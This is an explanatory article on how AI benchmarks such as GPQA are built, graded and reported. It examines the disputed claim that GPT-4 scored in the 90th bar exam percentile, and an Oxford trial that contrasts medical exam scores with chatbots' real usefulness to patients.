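# How AI benchmarks are built and why their headline scores often mislead

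## How a benchmark is built and how a score is produced

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, which is a list of reference answers. Every benchmark needs a grader to determine whether an answer is right. The grader can be the answer key, a program's tests, a person or another model. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage, called the headline score, and often as a place on a leaderboard, which ranks models by score.

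AI benchmarking comes from computer hardware, where buyers used benchmarks to choose among a growing range of machines, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). It became established in AI through speech recognition. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran its first speech-to-text benchmark in 1987, and the most advanced AI systems of the day failed to beat simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) connects that result with the long slump in funding and interest that followed. But DARPA also made shared tests the norm for AI research, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits this policy with helping to move the field from hand-written rules toward machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data. Researchers who had waited for infrequent evaluations could now measure small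 improvements as they made them.

ImageNet, a benchmark competition in classifying images, settled another argument in 2012. An eight-layer neural network called AlexNet beat the other programs by a wide margin, though most machine learning researchers had thought such networks impractical. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes AlexNet as the widely acknowledged starting point of the shift to deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models.

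### Choosing the ability and writing the items

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a good benchmark to follow from start to finish because David Rein and colleagues recorded how people did on every question when they built it. Every benchmark builder must first choose an ability to test. Rein and colleagues chose knowledge and reasoning in biology, physics and chemistry, at a level where a clever person from outside the field could not find the answer by searching the web.

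Nobody can test an ability directly, so benchmark builders turn it into tasks. For GPQA, Rein and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions with four options. The tasks may not fully capture the ability a benchmark is named for. Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. A high GPQA score, for example, is good evidence that a model can pick the right answer to a hard science question but weak evidence that it can plan an experiment. The problem is worst for tests with broad names. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues compare "general" benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the world. According to *AI off the Rails*, from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, the museum manages this only by having a door to the outside.

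Benchmark tasks are also chosen for convenience. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only questions with easily graded answers that a human expert could produce within several hours. These restrictions make a test cheaper to run, but they exclude much of what scientists do, such as interpreting images, working for months on one problem, or writing up a result that has no single correct form.

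The next step is to write the items. People with training in each field wrote GPQA's questions and were paid almost $100 an hour on average. Each question took roughly two hours of paid time, with half an hour for writing it and the rest for two experts and three non-experts to try it. The whole set cost about $120,000. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the questions, which asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist distinguish two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The energy of a state with lifetime τ is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, the uncertainty is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The answer is 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, because it is the only option larger than that.

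A physics student would find this fairly routine, but someone who had never learned the uncertainty relation would not know what to calculate. Meincke and colleagues call the questions "PhD-level", and news stories have since applied the phrase to the models instead.

### The answer key and the grader

In GPQA, the person who wrote each question also supplied its answer. To check the answer, Rein and colleagues had two other experts in the same field attempt the question. Across all the questions collected, these experts agreed with the writer's answer 65% of the time, so as many as 35% of the questions might be faulty. In a quarter of the disagreements, however, the expert's comments described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74% (65 plus a quarter of 35). Later writers sometimes misreport this figure. For example, *Sanity Checks for Long-Form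 Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents 74% as the experts' score after flawed questions are excluded, but the errors Rein and colleagues discounted were the experts' own mistakes.

GPQA defines a stricter subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, compared with 448 in the main benchmark. A question qualified if both experts chose the answer in the key, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong. Most published GPQA scores are for Diamond.

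Answer keys in other benchmarks have been checked less, and the effect on scores can be large. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts. Removing the questions there that the physicists found ambiguous or wrongly keyed cut the set from 202 to 116 and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47.3% to 78.7%. Some of that rise comes from the method, because the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had missed on every attempt. A question with a wrong key that the model happened to match would have stayed in. Still, the original 47.3% is hard to interpret as a measure of how much physics the model knew.

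The grader can fail even when the answer key is right. For GPQA, most evaluators use a short program that searches the model's reply for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, found models that scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing because they received no points for answers in the wrong format. Open-ended answers are harder to grade. In one problem that Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the same researchers traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the benchmark or its grader, and the other four to the model.

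Many newer benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers, which is better at recognizing correct answers that are written differently. But Epoch AI warns that the choice of grading model can substantially change the score.

### The human baseline

A score of 60% is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. GPQA has two. Experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field scored 65%, a figure also used to check the answer key. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, after spending more than half an hour per question on average with free use of the web. Guessing would have given 25%. The non-experts' low score is fairly strong evidence that the questions are "Google-proof", because the makers offered large bonuses for right answers.

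Those numbers date from GPQA's release, when OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%. Current models score far higher than both groups. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, ranks GPT-6 Astra first on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* results page, at 96.3%.

The 65% expert score that the same page gives for Diamond comes from the unfiltered collection, so comparing it with the model's score on Diamond is faulty. That collection includes questions with wrong answer keys, which experts could not be expected to "get right". Rein and colleagues created Diamond to remove most of those questions, so experts should score higher on it, and the model's lead over them should be smaller than 31 points. The non-experts' 34% does not apply to Diamond either. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so their score on it cannot exceed a third, whatever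 their skill. A headline comparison between a model and "human experts" depends on which experts answered which questions, and how much time they had.

### Deciding what to publish

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that researchers put their test questions on the internet, although statistical theory implies that the questions should be kept locked away. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress despite having little theory behind them.

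Making a benchmark public did less harm when benchmarks supplied their own training data, separate from the test questions. Language models instead learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and their developers rarely say exactly what those collections contain. This creates a risk of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. If a model has trained on a page that gives the quantum-state question and its answer, a correct reply may show only that the model memorized the page.

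One defence is a private test set, which the builders keep unpublished so that developers cannot train on it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, keeps its official solutions private. Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmark's 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues could not obtain the official solutions, so they derived their own for 56 of the problems. The same model scored 82.6% on these, with the wording of the questions unchanged. They attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official solutions, others cannot easily determine exactly where the two evaluations differ.

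### Running a model on the questions

Evaluators run a model through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and budget used for the test. Two groups that report a score on "GPQA Diamond" may have used quite different harnesses. Epoch AI compared four common software packages and found that each worded the instructions differently. The packages also differed in default temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. When Epoch varied these settings for one OpenAI model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on 198 questions.

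For a simple multiple-choice test, the wording of the prompt now matters little on average, but other parts of the harness matter more. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 85.9% when it can reason at length before answering and 79.6% when it cannot; the first setting used about five times as much text per question. In tests where models act as agents, taking many steps with tools, Epoch AI found that changing only the surrounding software shifted scores on one programming benchmark by up to 15%. Technical failures can also lower scores. A company that hosts a model may cut its replies short, and Anthropic describes how a brief spike in memory use can shut down a coding task that the model would otherwise have completed.

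The number of tries is easier to overlook, because language models often answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that a model gets the quantum-state question right on 60 tries out of 100. Its result on this one item depends on the rule:

| Rule for counting the item | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all tries | 60% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 97.7% chance of passing |
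| Right on all four of four tries | 12.4% chance of passing |
| Right on most of the 100 tries | Pass |
| Right on at least 90 of the 100 tries | Fail |

The rule in the second row goes by the name pass@4. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the general formula, which comes from OpenAI's work on its Codex programming model. If evaluators collect n answers to an item and c of them are correct, then

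pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the collection are all wrong. Averaging over the items gives the score for the benchmark. Pass@k is a sensible measure when someone can cheaply tell which of several answers works, as with a program that either runs or crashes. It flatters a model whose user would have to take the first answer on trust.

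The prompt can change the 60 itself. Meincke and colleagues put every Diamond question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 100 times with a polite opening and 100 times with a commanding one. Accuracy differed between the two versions by 61 percentage points on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These were the largest gaps among the 198 questions, but with 100 tries per version, chance cannot explain them. The differences largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark, but that doesn't help a user who has only one question to ask.

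Tools can change what the item tests. A calculator would hardly help with the quantum-state question, since the difficulty lies in knowing what to calculate. But Epoch AI notes that a model with web access may find the original dataset, or a site that has copied parts of it. If it does, the question tests its ability to look things up. Evaluators who allow searching have to maintain a list of blocked sites.

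### From many answers to one number

The last step is to average the results. In most benchmarks every item counts equally, and the headline score is the share answered correctly under whichever rule for repeated tries the evaluator has chosen. That rule alone can change the score a lot. With the standard GPQA prompt, Meincke and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 47% of the Diamond questions when a majority of 100 tries had to be correct, about 36% when 90 had to be, and about 30% when all 100 had to be. Someone guessing afresh each time would almost never be right 100 times running, so their remark that the last figure is barely above random guessing is a little harsh. The rule still matters for newer models. On a condensed-matter physics benchmark, before any corrections, Ansari and colleagues measured 61% for GPT-5.6 Sol as an average over four tries and 72% when one correct try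 in four was enough.

Some evaluators have begun to report consistency directly. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of reasoning about scientific images, runs each of its 161 tasks three times. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model reached 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

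Headline scores also usually leave out the uncertainty in an average. A confidence interval is the range of values compatible with a measured score, given chance variation. When Meincke and colleagues required 90 correct tries out of 100, GPT-4o scored 11 points above guessing, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 20 points. A reader who saw only the 11 would not know that 198 questions give such a rough estimate. Combining benchmarks also involves choosing which ones to include, as Artificial Analysis does when it merges nine into a single "Intelligence Index". Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests.

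A benchmark is saturated when top models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. On 1 September 2026, the two best models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard scored 95.45% and 95.20%, a difference of half a question out of 198. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Errors in the answer key make scores near the maximum even less informative. Rein and colleagues' selection procedure probably left few bad questions in Diamond, but an expert can agree with a wrong key for a wrong reason, and nobody has measured how often that happened. On any such question, a model earns the point only by giving the key's wrong answer.

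## GPT-4 and the 90th percentile on the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, along with the model's results on many exams written for people. The bar exam, which most US states require people to pass before they can practice law, drew the most attention. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%.

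The press immediately repeated the figure, and legal scholars did too. LawNext's *GPT takes the bar exam again* (2023) had it in the headline, and Forbes reported that "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". But a percentile is a rank within a group of people, and OpenAI did not identify the group.

### The exam and GPT-4's score

GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, a twelve-hour test shared by many states. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essay questions are worth another 120 points. The last 80 come from two performance tests, in which examinees use a file of documents and some legal materials to write something a lawyer might write, such as a memo. In most states that use the exam, 270 points is enough to pass.

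*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of about 68% for people. The researchers gave its written answers an average of 4.2 points out of 6. Two of the four researchers came from Casetext, a company whose new legal assistant ran on GPT-4. On the exam's scale, the model scored 157 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing, for a total of 297, while OpenAI reports 298.

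Either score is a comfortable pass. The dispute is about how GPT-4 ranked against people.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. OpenAI explained how it had calculated percentiles for several other exams but cited no source for its bar exam percentile. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found the likely source in a footnote to a draft of Katz and colleagues' paper. The footnote put GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile, citing a chart that was "generally available online".

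The best-known percentile charts came from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers used this chart.

States hold the exam in July and February, and most February test takers have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 test takers were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 282 in July and 264 in February. Illinois now requires 266 to pass, so more than half of the February group would have failed.

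February examinees still score lower on average than July examinees. The national average on the multiple-choice half was 131.2 in February 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Multistate Bar Examination mean score inches up for February exam*, and 140.7 in July, according to TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall*.

### GPT-4's rank in other groups

Martínez kept OpenAI's score of 298 and recalculated the rank against different groups of people. The first row below shows the February comparison.

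| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from another Illinois chart. July takers are the closest match for OpenAI's phrase "test takers", and GPT-4 ranks in the top third of them. But about 23% of July takers nationally are repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time takers.

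For this he assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and standard deviation. Official data give first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, so he used the same mean there and doubled it to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the standard deviation, σ, from the pass mark and pass rate in New York:

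σ = (x − μ) / z,

where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the position on a standard bell curve that has the failing share of candidates below it. His results imply a σ of roughly 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, and about 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

For the last row, he removed everyone who scored below 270, which on his curve is 31% of first-timers. GPT-4 beat 62 of every 100 first-timers, including the 31 who failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. The abstract of his paper lists about the 48th percentile, but his own tables give that figure for a score of 300, so 45 is the better estimate for GPT-4.

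Some of Martínez's assumptions are rough. He had no data on how widely first-timers' scores vary on each half of the exam, so he used the spread for all July takers. To rank GPT-4's writing among people who passed, he removed everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half. Some people pass with weaker essays because they do well on multiple choice, so his 15th-percentile estimate is probably somewhat too low. He concedes that the cutoff is unrealistic but expects the errors on the two halves to balance out. Better data probably wouldn't support the original claim, since on his curve a first-timer needs more than 330 points to reach the 90th percentile.

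### Doubts about the essay grades

These estimates all assume the score of 298 is correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half 50 times and got almost exactly the same accuracy, 75.6%. When he included worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 79.5%, which would put it at the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on that half. Accuracy fell to 70.9%, or the 64th percentile, when the prompt only told GPT-4 to answer the question.

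The written half is harder to check. Official graders follow a detailed scoring guide for each question and train together on a set of 30 essays until their marks agree. Two members of Katz's team, a law professor and a practicing attorney, instead agreed on scores by comparing GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" published by state bars. Nobody knows what marks those answers received. The two graders also knew they were reading a model's work, although outside lawyers who were later shown samples gave marks at least as high.

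Katz and colleagues also changed the task slightly by splitting each question into parts and giving GPT-4 one part at a time, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. People taking the exam get the whole question at once.

Small grading errors would change GPT-4's rank substantially. Martínez estimates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer for its writing, it would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test-takers on the written half of the exam. It would still pass the exam easily. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce official grading, and published all of GPT-4's written answers so others could judge them.

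### The researchers' reply

Reuters covered an early version of Martínez's paper in May 2023 and asked the original researchers to respond. Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative. They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set back later law students.

Neither point justifies using the February group. On the Illinois chart for July, the 90th percentile is 320. GPT-4's 298 would reach it only if every July candidate had scored about 22 points lower, and even the February median was only 18 points below July's. If the researchers did mark the essays too harshly, that would be a reason to raise GPT-4's score, which they did not do.

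They also told Reuters that they would clear up public confusion in the final version of their paper. The main text of that version, published in April 2024, gives no percentile for the whole exam. OpenAI has not defended the figure in any detail. When Live Science asked about the critique for its article *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to a line in the technical report that names the groups that had run the exam.

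Some later papers, such as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), use the corrected numbers, but others, such as *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), still repeat the original claim that GPT-4 outperformed 90% of human test takers. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* page lists GPT-4's score as 0.900, which confuses its percentile rank with its share of the points, 0.745 (298 out of 400).

### From passing the exam to practicing law

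Even a correct percentile would not show that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. Martínez points out that the exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any one state, and that legal work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Test-takers also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high rank means less than it would on a competitive entrance exam.

He adds that people take the exam without books, while a model has been trained on a huge amount of legal text. Lawyers can look things up too, so this difference matters less for the model's usefulness than for what a pass implies. Most candidates have spent at least seven years in higher education before they sit the exam, and their training covers much that the exam leaves out. A model with the same score may lack the skills the exam doesn't test. Katz and colleagues warned that GPT-4 could invent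 sources and that people should check its work.

Newer models do much better on exams. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (March 2026) reported that three general-purpose models answered 177 to 187 of 200 bar exam questions correctly, or 88.5% to 93.5%. Descrybe sells a competing product, so it had no incentive to inflate their scores.

Professors at the University of Maryland have given models their law school finals and graded them on the same curve as their students. GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades from B+ down to D, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025). In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 ranged from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5 did about as well, with two A+s and nothing below B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors suggest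 progress may have stalled. But grades this close to the top of the scale leave little room to detect further improvement.

Direct tests of legal work began to appear in 2025. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared legal AI products with lawyers on tasks such as summarizing documents and marking up contracts. The products often matched or beat the lawyers and worked much faster, according to LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025). The comparison group matters here too. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* notes that a single outsourcing firm, Cognia Law, supplied the lawyers. Specialists at a large law firm might have set a higher standard. *Judge AI* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that compare models with students or research assistants, whose work may not represent that of experienced professionals.

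The most demanding recent test is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. In one of its public example tasks, a model gets contracts from a company up for sale, along with an internal memo. It has to find every clause that a change of ownership could trigger and write a report for the deal team. Other language models then grade the work against a list of criteria, and the model passes a task only if its work meets all of them.

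On 19 November 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the 120 tasks. Both figures can be true because each task gives a model many chances to miss a criterion. If a task had 35 criteria and a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27).

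A model can meet the criteria and still make errors elsewhere in its work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore also checks each piece of work for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source documents do not support, and gives no credit to work that contains a serious one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, and its final score was 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 averaged 0.03 and had the highest final score, 20.8%. It belongs to a line of GPT-6 models set up for legal research, described in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026).

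The 27% score doesn't measure the share of legal work that AI can do. Neither leaderboard has a human baseline, and a busy lawyer might also miss one item on a long list. A supervising lawyer might fix some misses in a minute, while others could ruin a deal, but the pass rate counts them the same. Harvey also had to correct the test recently by removing 17 criteria that no model could have met.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the best pass rate on an earlier version of the benchmark's tasks rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. All three work for micro1, which makes its own legal benchmarks. No model has yet completed a full case on one of them, LegalReasonBench.

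Zhang and colleagues also looked for effects outside benchmarks. In US federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with someone representing themselves reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. The rise was especially large in several types of case that require a lot of drafting, which is consistent with people using AI to write their own filings but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that courts dismiss such AI-assisted complaints more often than others. Companies show no clear sign of using AI to bring more legal work in-house.

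## Medical exam scores compared with results among patients and doctors

Doctors must pass a licensing exam before they can practice. MedQA, the most widely used medical benchmark, takes its multiple-choice questions from these exams. People need about 60% to pass, and the best models now answer nearly every question correctly. In Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, grants that AI is very good at "getting a 100% pass rate" but adds, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

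A medical exam question summarizes a patient's symptoms, history and test results in a paragraph, then lists the possible answers. The person who wrote it has already decided which facts the reader needs.

More recent headlines are about models beating doctors rather than passing exams, but the models often still work from a summary of the case. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. According to TechSpot, the researchers, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, gave the model health records from real clinical cases. Hospital staff had already questioned and examined these patients and written down what they found. The result is therefore good evidence that a model can interpret a medical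 record, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a patient at home types "my head really hurts" into a chatbot.

### The Oxford trial

About one in six American adults ask a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026). The paper reports a randomized trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested whether this helps.

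Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best of five courses of action for each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and their combined lists became the answer key.

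The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each of them one or two of ten scenarios, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one on Meta's Llama 3, and one on Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Each group supplied 600 answers.

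The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same two questions.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
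| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone and in about 69% of their conversations with participants. Command R+ ranked last alone but first in conversation, although its lead in conversation was within the margins of error.

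The participants' own answers were much worse still. When a model had mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's answer left it out about half the time, possibly more.

### Where the information got lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant given the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

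Two people given the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first person to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists this kind of inconsistency as one of three main problems, along with users not knowing what to say and models mixing good advice with bad. But GPT-4o's mistake here was to advise the first person without asking whether the headache came on suddenly, as a doctor would have.

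Some of the errors were not caused by information the participant left out. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency service. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, though they had little to do with the patient's problem.

Participants also struggled to use what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

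Better lists of suggestions would help, but even strong models are weak at producing them. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues tested models they considered state-of-the-art. The models were very accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing possible diagnoses.

The scoring rule probably exaggerates the fall from 94.9% somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favors long answers. Participants wrote short answers, while a model asked to name every relevant condition can easily list several. The comparison between participants with and without a chatbot is fairer, since people wrote the answers in both groups. The researchers also included that comparison in the plan they registered in advance, but added the tests of models alone later.

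### Chatbot users and the control group

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the control group did not succeed 1.76 times as often. If just under 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 48% of the control group's would be. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags".

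The choice of what to do next matters more to a patient, and the trial found no significant difference between the groups in how often they got it right. Across all groups, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Even working alone, the models averaged only 56.3%.

Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, says in the university's announcement that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous", and some of the advice in the transcripts certainly was. But the chatbot users as a group chose no worse than people who searched the web, so the trial is better evidence that these chatbots failed to help than that they did harm. Users may not have noticed this lack of benefit, since those who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions.

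### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether the usual tests would have predicted these results. They picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model. The models nearly always did better on the exam questions than the people using them did on the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the participants' answers were right.

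The exam scores also did not show which scenarios would cause trouble. This finding is less certain because some scenarios had few matching questions. Only six were about tinnitus, for example, so one more correct answer would have raised a model's score on that topic by about 17 percentage points. Scores this rough would hide any moderate relationship.

There is still reason to expect a gap, because an exam question supplies the facts and tests only whether a model can get from them to the right answer. A chatbot user has to supply the facts and then recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. The participants had trouble with both of these steps, which MedQA leaves out.

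Another common method is to have a language model play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%.

The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. When they did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about 2 to 3 points better on average. How well the simulated patients named conditions had no relationship to how well real participants did.

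Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge probably didn't work very well, because a prompt cannot remove what it learned in training, such as that a sudden headache is more alarming than a gradual one. It also takes account of the whole scenario and writes clear messages, while many of the people in the trial did neither.

### Newer models and professional users

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. Users could well do better with a model that asked about the onset of a headache, because it would pick up some of the details they leave out, or with one that gave a single clear recommendation, because they would be less likely to make a bad choice. But a higher exam score isn't evidence of either improvement,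 and only a trial with real users could show how much the gap has narrowed.

The written scenarios may also have made the gap look larger than it is. Participants were paid £2.25 to describe pain they had only read about, whereas someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to mention it. On the other hand, a frightened patient may think less clearly than a volunteer, and the scenarios used common conditions that many people would recognize.

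Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and a later study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. If a doctor overrules a model when it is right and follows it when it is wrong, a more accurate model may not lead to better decisions.

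### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors it beat

King's colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark that leaves out the neat summary (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). It uses 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published to teach doctors about difficult diagnoses. The doctor or AI being tested gets only two or three sentences at first. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near the tonsils, and has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a single diagnosis.

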